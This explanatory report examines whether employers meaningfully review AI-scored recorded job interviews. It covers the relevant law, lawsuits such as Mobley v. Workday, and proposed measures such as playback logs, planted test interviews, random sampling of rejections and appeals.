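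Within 30 days of a rejection, a covered employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in it. On request, the employer must offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must not defer to the software's output. The rule against deferring addresses automation bias as well as rubber-stamping.

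The applicant can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data, but not to change a score. If the software had transcribed "defused" as "refused", as in the earlier example, she could plausibly have the transcript corrected and then ask a person to reconsider the decision. Her only recourse would be the human review if the transcript was accurate but the model scored a good answer too low.

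As in the UK, both remedies may come too late, because an employer could reject someone on 5 January and not send the notice until 4 February. The October draft would have required the employer to pause the rejection, where possible, while correcting the data.

Applicants can't sue under the new law if an employer ignores these duties. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A federal court order has temporarily barred him from starting enforcement, so employers' duties may begin before anyone can penalise a breach.

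### Why human review doesn't remove liability for discrimination

Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds. An applicant can allege that an employer deliberately treated her worse on one of these grounds. She can also allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral-looking practice, such as a test with a cut-off, puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The employer can generally defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

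A recruiter's involvement isn't a defence in itself. Suppose software advances 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. A recruiter watches the recordings of all 100 people it advanced and picks half from each group, leaving 30 and 20. The second group's selection rate is still two-thirds of the first's, the same as before her review. She didn't review the applicants the software rejected, so she couldn't reverse any of those rejections.

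An employer also cannot excuse a discriminatory test by evening out its overall selection rates later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that Black employees who failed a promotion test could challenge it even though the employer ultimately promoted a higher share of Black candidates than white ones.

Human review can still affect a case. If recruiters examined each applicant's answers and often disagreed with the software, the employer could argue that the score didn't cause the outcome. Records of that review would support the argument. But if the reviewers' own decisions were discriminatory, the records would help the applicant.

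Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate impact cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, and the Justice Department to stop using the theory. The EEOC's guidance on AI in hiring has also disappeared. The order didn't repeal the law, so applicants can still sue. Connecticut law has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim since October 2026, according to Mills.

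### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that began in 2023, could do more than any other to settle who is liable. Workday sells software that employers use to manage applications and staff. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him. He says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies using the tools, in several cases within hours of applying (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026).

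If the timing is as he alleges, it raises doubts about whether anyone read those applications. But it doesn't prove that an AI score caused the rejections, since a fixed rule about a required licence could reject applicants just as fast. A slow rejection doesn't show that a person was involved either, because employers can delay automated emails for days.

Mobley sued Workday, the vendor, rather than the employers that turned him down. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that she did so partly to avoid loopholes in liability. If discrimination law didn't cover vendors that screen applicants for employers, a rejected applicant might have nobody to hold responsible for the screening tool's design.

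Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, and that each customer chooses which features to use.

This defence depends on what the employers' staff did. If recruiters considered each application independently, Workday's claim that it made no decisions is stronger. If they usually approved whatever the software recommended, the plaintiffs can more plausibly say that employers delegated the decisions to the software. A vendor therefore has its own legal interest in whether customers review low scorers, even though it can't force them to. This is an inference from both sides' arguments, and the court hasn't ruled on it.

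In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. She found that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a common policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*.

On 22 June 2026, Lin let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software penalised signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment (CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*). Two weeks later, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. Federal appeals courts elsewhere disagree with that decision. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have limited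 such claims to existing employees, according to HR Dive.

In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to represent everyone the tools had screened. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. It argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. According to Workday, the plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. On those figures, AI screening was available at only about 18% of the employers.

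If Workday is right, applicants can't tell from a rejection whether software ranked them, as Mimi Berger also found after her restaurant interview. This doesn't show that the tools were fair or that people read the applications. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The disputed features screen applications rather than score recorded interviews.

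### The Eightfold suit and the HireVue complaint

In January 2026, two job applicants sued the hiring software company Eightfold in California. They allege that Eightfold compiled information about applicants and scored their likelihood of success without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that covers background reports as well as credit scores. Eightfold has said that it works with data that candidates share or its customers provide.

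If the law applies to such scores, an employer would have to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors. These duties would apply even if a recruiter had carefully reviewed the report. Applicants could learn their scores, but they wouldn't learn whether anyone had opened their interviews. The law might also not cover a vendor that only scores answers on an employer's behalf, so a ruling against Eightfold wouldn't necessarily apply to recorded interviews.

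The complaint against HireVue and Intuit does concern a recorded interview. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado filed it with the state's civil rights agency and the EEOC in March 2025, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had sought a promotion. Money Talks News calls it a lawsuit, but it was not filed in court. The complaint alleges violations of Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

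The woman alleges that Intuit refused her request for captions written by a person, that the automated interview disadvantaged her, and that Intuit later rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies deny the allegations, and HireVue has said Intuit did not use HireVue's AI assessment in that interview.

Disability law generally requires an employer to make reasonable adjustments so that an applicant can compete fairly. Watching the recording afterwards doesn't meet that duty if she couldn't follow the questions. A reviewer might notice the problem and offer another interview, but one who didn't know why her answers were weak could confirm the rejection. The dispute over whether AI scored her also shows why an applicant may need the employer's records before she can describe what happened.

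### What could a lawsuit uncover?

A lawsuit can uncover more about unwatched recordings than an audit or a notice. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. An applicant's lawyers could request the playback log and the time of the rejection, and ask the recruiter how she decided. If the log showed that she rejected 300 people in ten minutes without opening a recording, she would find it hard to claim that she had considered their answers.

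Few cases are likely to get that far. CNA reports little litigation over employers' use of AI hiring tools, partly because many applicants don't know when employers use them. Some evidence may also stay secret. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. That ruling concerned tests of the software, so it wouldn't necessarily protect a playback log, which records what recruiters opened.

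*Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions showing that an employer can also defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether it used AI.

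## What would make employers review recordings and prove that they did?

An employer can easily prove that someone opened a recording, because the interview software can log it. Proving that the person considered the answers is harder and requires a test, such as putting strong interviews with falsely low scores in the reviewer's queue. Research supports parts of these measures, but no published trial appears to have tested whether any of them makes recruiters review more recorded interviews.

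### A plan for overseeing scored interviews

Gaube and colleagues developed their oversight framework in 2025 and applied it to recorded interviews in an appendix. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an employer has to assign people to it and train them. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person was present.

In their example, software transcribes each applicant's answers and gives a score from 0 to 100% fit. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. The main danger is that poor sound leads to transcription errors and low scores, especially for people whose first language isn't English. Staff watch for this at three levels:

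- The hiring manager checks each interview for transcription errors, bad sound and accents that the software may handle badly. If the score looks unreliable, she ignores it and assesses the applicant herself.
- A technician monitors the scores of different groups over time and can stop the scoring.
- Compliance officers decide whether reported problems are unfair to a group, and can also stop the scoring.

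People at each level report problems to the others. A manager might notice a garbled sentence that no dashboard would show, and a technician could then check whether the same thing had happened to 200 other applicants.

The example is hypothetical, and nobody has tested it on real applicants. It also relies on a tool that warns the manager when a transcript has a high word error rate. Calculating that rate requires comparing the transcript with a correct one, which an employer wouldn't have for a new interview. The tool would have to estimate the rate, perhaps from the transcription software's confidence ratings, and would miss errors that had high ratings. A manager who opened only the files with warnings would also miss a good answer that the software transcribed correctly but scored too low.

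The framework's hiring example doesn't include a log of what the manager opened, although its air traffic control example includes tamper-proof logs and tools for replaying incidents. An employer that copied the hiring example could fill every role it describes and still be unable to prove that the manager had looked at anyone's answers. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that errors may go undetected when there are many applicants and little time.

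### What should a log contain?

A log helps when responsibility for review is unclear, because a hiring manager can check whether the recruiter opened a file instead of assuming so. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend an audit trail for hiring software that covers its version, settings, vendor updates and any manual overrides. It would show what the software did to each applicant, but an employer would need to add entries about the reviewer.

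| Log entry | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and cut-off in use | Which applicants a faulty update affected |
| Who opened the recording or transcript, when, and which parts | Whether anyone saw the answers before the decision |
| When the reviewer first saw the score | Whether she could have formed her own view first |
| Decision, reason and any override | Whether she changed the result, and why |

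This kind of logging is technically simple. Dell'Acqua used it in his experiment, but he didn't test whether recruiters look at more when they know they are being logged.

The obvious way to evade a log is to play videos without watching them. Some attempts are easy to spot, such as when a recruiter plays 48 ten-minute recordings, or eight hours of video, in one hour. But if she leaves a ten-minute video running muted in another tab, the log entry looks the same as if she had watched it.

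A minimum viewing time wouldn't solve this. If people speak at 150 words a minute and a recruiter reads at 250, she can read the transcript of a ten-minute interview in six minutes. Requiring her to play the whole recording would penalise her for a legitimate way of reviewing it, but would still allow a video played on mute to pass. Logs are therefore more useful for identifying files that nobody opened than for judging how well somebody reviewed the rest.

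The log must also be hard to change. A recruiter could open a recording only after receiving a complaint and claim to have watched it earlier. Timestamps for each viewing and decision would expose this, as long as neither she nor her employer can edit them.

### Reporting the review rate for rejected applicants

Recruiters may skip the recordings of low-scoring applicants partly because managers measure how fast they fill a job and not how many recordings they leave unopened. An employer could change that incentive by reporting separate review rates for the applicants it advances and those it rejects, and discussing both rates when it assesses its recruiting team.

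An employer could evade the measure by never replying to people instead of formally rejecting them. Suppose 1,000 people complete an interview. The employer advances 100, formally rejects 50 after watching their recordings, and never replies to the other 850. It could report a 100% review rate for both groups, even though it reviewed only 50 (5.6%) of the 900 people who didn't advance. To prevent this, the second group should include everyone who completed the interview and had not advanced when the vacancy closed.

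The review rate also depends on what counts as a review. A recruiter can reach 100% by glancing at scores if opening an applicant's profile page counts, or by clicking "play" and moving on if opening the recording counts. The more her manager rewards a high rate, the more reason she has to do this. The employer therefore needs a separate measure of how well she reviews.

### Rating the answers before seeing the score

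Having recruiters rate an interview before they see its score is meant to prevent excessive trust in the score, since they can't simply copy it. Wilson and colleagues provide indirect support, because their participants followed biased recommendations that they saw before choosing. The experiment didn't test whether people who have already committed to a rating will stick to it.

Zhao and Wei propose randomised tests of how software affects reviewers. A useful test, in their view, would compare at least four arrangements:

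- people deciding alone;
- people who see the AI's prediction;
- people who also see a reason linked to evidence;
- a system that passes some cases to people or asks for more information.

Researchers would measure how long decisions take, how often reviewers correct errors, how serious the remaining errors are, and whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups of applicants. They could easily add a group of reviewers who rate each interview before seeing the software's score.

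If the dashboard lists interviews from best to worst, the recruiter can guess the score from an interview's position, so the software must shuffle the list and hide the colours. She could also give everyone three out of five and wait for the score to appear, but her manager can detect that by checking how much her ratings vary.

The log should keep both the reviewer's first rating and any revision. Suppose she rates 60 interviews highly, finds that the software scored them all low, and lowers 54 of her ratings. Her final ratings are then poor evidence of an independent check, even if the software is the better judge. The employer could ask a second person, who hasn't seen the scores, to rate those 54 interviews.

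Recruiters can rate only the interviews they watch, so this measure does not help with unopened recordings. In a large hiring drive, an employer would probably use it for a random sample of interviews.

### Putting known errors in the queue

An employer could use planted errors all year, not only as a one-off test of reviewers. A recruiter who knows that any bottom-tier file might contain a strong interview has a reason to open some. She also gets feedback that hiring rarely provides, because her manager can tell her which good applicants she missed.

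Two planted recordings a week take each recruiter only about 20 minutes to watch, and after ten weeks the employer has 20 results per recruiter. Some recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study improved after a round with feedback, but that doesn't show that planted interviews would have the same effect.

Recruiters could evade a test that uses planted recordings by warning one another about faces they recognize from earlier tests. An employer that wants good results could plant only obvious errors, such as a transcript in the wrong language. New recordings of varying difficulty would reduce both problems.

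The employer should pay volunteers to record the false interviews used to test staff, instead of reusing interviews from real applicants, who were trying to get a job. It also needs to keep the false interviews out of the real ranking, where a volunteer could push a real applicant below the cut-off.

### A named reviewer who has enough time

Naming one person as responsible for each review stops the recruiter and the hiring manager from each leaving it to the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would blur between two officially designated overseers. They propose clearer roles and accountability.

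In their framework, a named reviewer must also have the right information, notice the relevant part and interpret it correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is practical at that point. A recruiter who can see only "bottom tier" lacks the right information, while one who hears a good answer but cannot reopen a rejection has no practical way to act on it.

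Sharma and Molamohammadi add that employers should train recruiters on when and how to overrule the software, decide who can change it, set thresholds for suspending it, and have a manual process ready for when they suspend it.

The employer also needs to give the reviewer enough hours for her workload. If a recruiter has 40 hours to decide on 600 recorded interviews, she has four minutes for each, which is less than half of a typical ten-minute recording. Formal authority doesn't give her time to watch the rest. Gaube and colleagues warn that targets can reward people for quickly accepting an AI's output, and that organisations can blame individual overseers for failures they had no real power to prevent. An employer that names a reviewer should therefore also record how many hours it gave her.

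### Inviting only as many people as staff can review

An employer can also tackle the workload at its source. The number of people it can invite is

invitations = (staff hours × 60) ÷ (minutes per review × completion rate)

Suppose staff have 100 hours to review recordings, and each review takes 12 minutes, including notes. They can review 500 recordings. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, only 40% of people invited to a recorded interview completed it. At that rate, the employer could invite 1,250 people and expect to review every recording. If it asked for three one-minute answers and allowed five minutes per review, it could invite 3,000.

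The 70,000-person trial of AI interviewers suggests that people can assess interviews on a large scale when an employer plans for it, though Chicago Booth doesn't say whether the assessors used recordings or transcripts.

The drawback is that somebody must choose whom to invite. If 10,000 people apply and the employer invites 1,250, it rejects the other 8,750 before the interview, perhaps with software that ranks CVs. An employer could then truthfully claim to review every interview while automating most rejections. Inviting fewer people could also hurt applicants with short work histories, who may need an interview to show what they can do.

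Employers could choose interviewees by lottery from the qualified applicants. This would avoid a second ranking, though strong applicants could lose by chance. Employers could also invite people in batches and stop once enough have passed. Both methods would reduce the number of people who spend half an hour on an interview that no one plans to watch.

### Sampling the rejections

An employer that can't review everyone can still estimate how often it wrongly rejects people by having trained reviewers examine the answers of a random sample of rejected applicants. Ordinary hiring records don't provide this feedback.

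Suppose an employer has rejected 9,900 people, draws 300 of them at random, and finds no wrongful rejection. If the true share of wrongful rejections is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is about

(1 − *p*)^300

If *p* is 1%, the probability of a clean sample is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and it is lower if *p* is higher. Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate of wrongful rejection is below about 1%. As many as 98 of the 9,900 people, just under 1%, could still have been wrongly rejected.

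Watching 300 ten-minute recordings takes 50 hours. The required sample barely grows with the number of applicants, so an employer that rejects 100,000 people also needs only about 300 recordings to support the same claim.

The claim assumes that reviewers recognise every wrongful rejection they see. If they recognise only a share *d*, the employer has to divide the limit by *d*:

| Recordings sampled, no errors found | Viewing time | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch half | Limit if they catch 15% |
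|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 hours | 4.9% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 300 | 50 hours | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 167 hours | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Good reviewers learn more from 300 recordings than poor reviewers do from a thousand. Planted errors can provide an estimate of *d*, though that estimate is also uncertain.

The employer must also define a wrongful rejection. An employer with 10,000 applicants for 100 places will turn away many who could do the job. A workable test is whether reviewers who haven't seen the score rate the rejected applicant at least as highly as the people who advanced. The sample should therefore include some applicants who advanced, and the reviewers shouldn't know which ones they are. Reviewers who know that every applicant in the sample was rejected may expect to agree with the rejections.

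A clean overall result can hide a problem for a small group. If one applicant in ten has an accent that the software transcribes badly, the sample of 300 will include only about 30 of them. Finding no errors among those 30 shows only that the group's error rate is probably below 9.5%. An employer worried about a particular group would need to sample extra recordings from that group.

If the sample contains one wrongful rejection, the limit rises to about 1.6%, but the cause matters more than the new figure. If a strong applicant was rejected because of a garbled transcript, others may have the same problem, and the employer can search for them. Sampling is most useful before the employer sends the rejections, because sampling afterwards may improve the next hiring round without helping anyone in this one.

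Even a perfect sample doesn't give every applicant a review. In this example, nobody reviews the answers of 9,600 rejected applicants, so under UK law the employer would still owe them the safeguards for automated decisions.

An employer could evade the measure by drawing a second sample when it dislikes the first, letting a recruiter choose the supposedly random files, or sampling only people just below the cut-off. Having an outsider draw the sample from the vendor's full list of completed interviews would prevent this.

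The closest existing practice that Zhao and Wei describe is a UK Department for Education tool that checks apprenticeship advertisements, not applicants. It runs 11 checks, sends samples to people according to risk, and passes an advertisement to a person if the software fails. In August 2026, before the tool was in use, the department published error figures for each check. One check had reportedly caught every problem, but the test included few real ones. Catching five out of five, for example, would be consistent with a long-run catch rate as low as 55% (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

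### Sending doubtful cases to people

An employer could have the software pass its least certain cases to a recruiter instead of sampling everyone equally. Zhao and Wei recommend measuring *coverage*, the share of cases the software still decides, and *selective risk*, its average loss on those cases, at different certainty cut-offs.

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If it instead passes the 200 least certain cases to people, and those include 60 of the errors, the software decides 80% of the cases and its error rate falls from 10% to 5% (40 ÷ 800). Staff would spend about 33 hours reviewing the 200 recordings.

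Sending reviewers the cases that the software marks as doubtful directs their time to applicants they are more likely to help. But it doesn't catch errors the software makes with high confidence, and an employer could set the cut-off so that almost no case counts as doubtful. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

### How should vendors and employers divide the work?

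The employer decides who reviews an interview and is usually legally responsible for discrimination, but only the vendor can inspect and repair the model. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a known fault may therefore go unfixed, because the employer and vendor have no obligation to coordinate.

Suppose a vendor installs a transcription update in March that handles a regional accent badly, and finds the fault in June. To identify the rejected applicants whom the faulty version scored and review their answers again, the employer needs both the vendor's record of updates and its own record of cut-offs. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that employers reassess past candidates in this way when they discover bias.

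The table combines their recommendations with the logging measures above.

| Task | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Record software updates | Keeps dates and old version details | Notes which version it used |
| Record cut-offs and overrides | Builds the function | Sets the cut-offs and gives reasons for overrides |
| Record which answers a person opened | Logs views and protects the log | Checks the log and acts on gaps |
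| Train reviewers | Explains known limits and biases | Teaches staff when to overrule a score |
| Correct a fault | Repairs the model or transcription | Reassesses affected applicants |

The contract should specify who pays for corrections and how quickly each side must act. It should also let the employer export the log, because an employer that changes vendors could otherwise lose its proof of review. A large employer can insist on such terms more easily than a small one that buys a standard product.

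Default settings may matter more than contract terms, because employers often keep the defaults. A vendor could show interviews in random order, hide each score until the recruiter enters a rating, and block bulk rejections until someone has reviewed a random sample. An employer that wanted less review would have to switch those settings off, and the log could record the change.

Vendors have a commercial reason not to do this, because they could lose customers to competitors that don't slow recruiters down. The ICO suggests vendors may need to give customers new guidance on human involvement, but employers can ignore guidance more easily than a locked button.

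### What could outsiders check?

An auditor doesn't need to watch any interviews to test an employer's claim that people review every applicant. She can draw a random sample of 50 names from the vendor's full list of rejected applicants and check whether anyone opened each person's answers before the decision. If the employer skipped 10% of rejected applicants, she has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of them in her sample (1 − 0.9^50). To test the quality of the reviews, she could plant errors for reviewers to catch or have other people rate some of the same recordings.

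Zhao and Wei describe an audit that shows the value of following applicants through the whole process. The auditors examined about 497,000 records from a public employment agency, covering seven human and automated stages between 2017 and 2022. The overall figures for men and women looked balanced, but they hid differences by salary, age and combinations of characteristics. The auditors couldn't tell how much the software, the staff or the data had contributed to these differences, partly because they lacked information on people's qualifications. Logs of what staff opened might help an auditor separate some of these causes.

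Employers can weaken an audit by choosing a friendly auditor or limiting what the auditor sees. Under New York City's law, vendors can refuse to take part in the audit. An audit of human review would therefore need access to the vendor's original log, not a spreadsheet the employer prepared.

Regulators could use the same methods, but according to Sharma and Molamohammadi, regulators usually check documents and audit reports rather than the systems themselves. In the ICO's red, amber and green case, the written policy would have passed a document check, but a regulator might have found the problem by reading the log entries for 50 randomly chosen red candidates.

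The ICO's 2024 audits of recruitment software providers led to almost 300 recommendations, according to Zhao and Wei. Participants at an ICO roundtable said that a key challenge is proving that human involvement is more than token. A standard log would give employers a way to prove this and give inspectors records to compare across companies.

Publishing review rates would let applicants compare employers before spending time on an interview. But the reporting rules in Illinois and New York City have produced few reports, so a publication requirement probably needs to define review clearly, prevent employers from exempting themselves, and have a regulator check compliance. Employers should also publish the share of planted errors that their reviewers caught, because otherwise an employer whose recruiters open every recording without correcting any errors would look best.

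### Telling applicants and letting them appeal

Employers could also use the log to add a sentence to the rejection message, such as "A recruiter read your answers on 3 May before making this decision" or "Software made this decision, and you can ask a person to review it." Applicants would then know whether they had a reason to appeal. Employers would find it harder to keep calling a process human-led if they were telling applicants that software made the decision.

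To be useful, an appeal should go to someone who didn't make the first decision and can't see the score, and it should finish before the employer fills the job. Employers could evade the right to appeal by hiding the form, sending the case back to the same recruiter, or answering after the job is filled. They can publish how long appeals take and how many succeed, but the success rate doesn't measure errors among all rejections, since people who appeal may differ from those who don't.

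The law firm DLA Piper calls the ICO's guidance "notably light" on how employers should handle such requests. The firm also says people increasingly use AI to write these requests, which could raise the number of appeals. DLA Piper sells help with these processes, so it has an interest in presenting them as difficult.

Human review might not make a rejection easier to bear. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) summarises a study of how people react when a person or an algorithm rejects their online job application. Immediate emotions didn't differ significantly, but brooding and self-blame were each about half a standard deviation higher among people rejected by a human. Perhaps applicants can dismiss an algorithm's assessment more easily than that of a person who has considered their answers.

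The study compared a human decision with an algorithmic one, so it doesn't show how applicants feel when a person reviews and confirms a rejection by software. It also measured feelings and coping, not whether applicants considered the process fair or wanted a chance to correct a mistake.

HKUST (2026), an article from the Hong Kong university's business school, similarly suggests that people may accept bad news more readily from AI. It warns organisations not to exploit this, because people may be less aware of bias in AI than in humans. It recommends clear explanations, formal appeals and human review. Employers may therefore receive few complaints about automated rejections because applicants accept them, even if the decisions were wrong.

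### Cost, surveillance and privacy

These measures cost much less than watching everything. For a drive with 10,000 ten-minute recordings and 9,900 rejections, the viewing time could be:

- 50 hours for a random sample of 300 rejections;
- 17 hours for 100 planted errors;
- 83 hours for appeals, if 5% of those rejected ask for one.

The total is 150 hours, compared with 1,667 for watching every recording. At £30 an hour, the 150 hours would cost £4,500, or 45p per applicant. The estimate leaves out training, software and time spent investigating problems. It could also be too low for AI interviewers, because recruiters took longer to review their notes in the trial that eWeek reported.

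Recruiters may object that playback logs put them under surveillance. The logs record when recruiters worked, how fast, and how often they disagreed with the software, and a manager could use them to push recruiters to work faster, which would defeat the logs' purpose. An employer can limit the risk by logging only what happens to an applicant's file, reporting most results for the whole team, and not judging performance by viewing speed. The employer doesn't need webcams or eye tracking. But planted errors test individuals, so an employer that wants to know who needs training can't avoid some monitoring.

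Employers may keep applicants' recordings for longer as evidence, which affects the applicants' privacy. The ICO's 2024 audits found that some recruitment providers collected too much data and kept it indefinitely.

An employer can prove that a review happened without keeping the video. It could delete the recording when the appeal period ends and keep only the log entry, the reviewer's rating and her reason. Zhao and Wei, discussing Chinese rules, likewise recommend classifying each record by type before deciding how long to keep it.

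Under this compromise, once the recording is deleted, nobody can check whether the reviewer's rating was reasonable or reassess an applicant if the vendor discovers a fault a year later. Keeping transcripts for longer than videos would still allow some of these checks, though a transcript can contain sensitive information and may be wrong.

### Is honest automation better than nominal review?

Some employers might do better to admit that software makes the decision and offer a good appeal. DLA Piper expects many UK employers with large numbers of applicants to do this, because meaningful human involvement in every decision is hard to achieve. Applicants would at least know how the decision was made, and staff could spend their time on those who appeal.

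To see when that argument works, suppose software rejects 900 people, 45 of whom deserved to advance. A careful reviewer corrects 85% of the errors she sees, while one who defers to the software's score corrects 15%. With clear notices, 20% of rejected applicants appeal.

| Approach | Recordings watched | Time | Wrongful rejections corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential review of everyone | 900 | 150 hours | About 7 |
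| Honest automation, with careful review of appeals | 180 | 30 hours | About 8 |
| Careful review of everyone | 900 | 150 hours | About 38 |

Honest automation takes a fifth of the time that deferential review does and corrects slightly more errors, but it corrects far fewer than careful review of everyone. The result depends heavily on how many people appeal. If only 5% do, careful review of their recordings corrects about two errors.

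The people who don't appeal may be the ones who most need a review, such as those who don't understand the notice or assume the software must be right. Reviewing a random sample of recordings could reveal a fault that affects them, and the employer could then reassess everyone with the same problem.

This option is mainly open to UK employers, because a good appeal process doesn't create an exception to the EU's ban.
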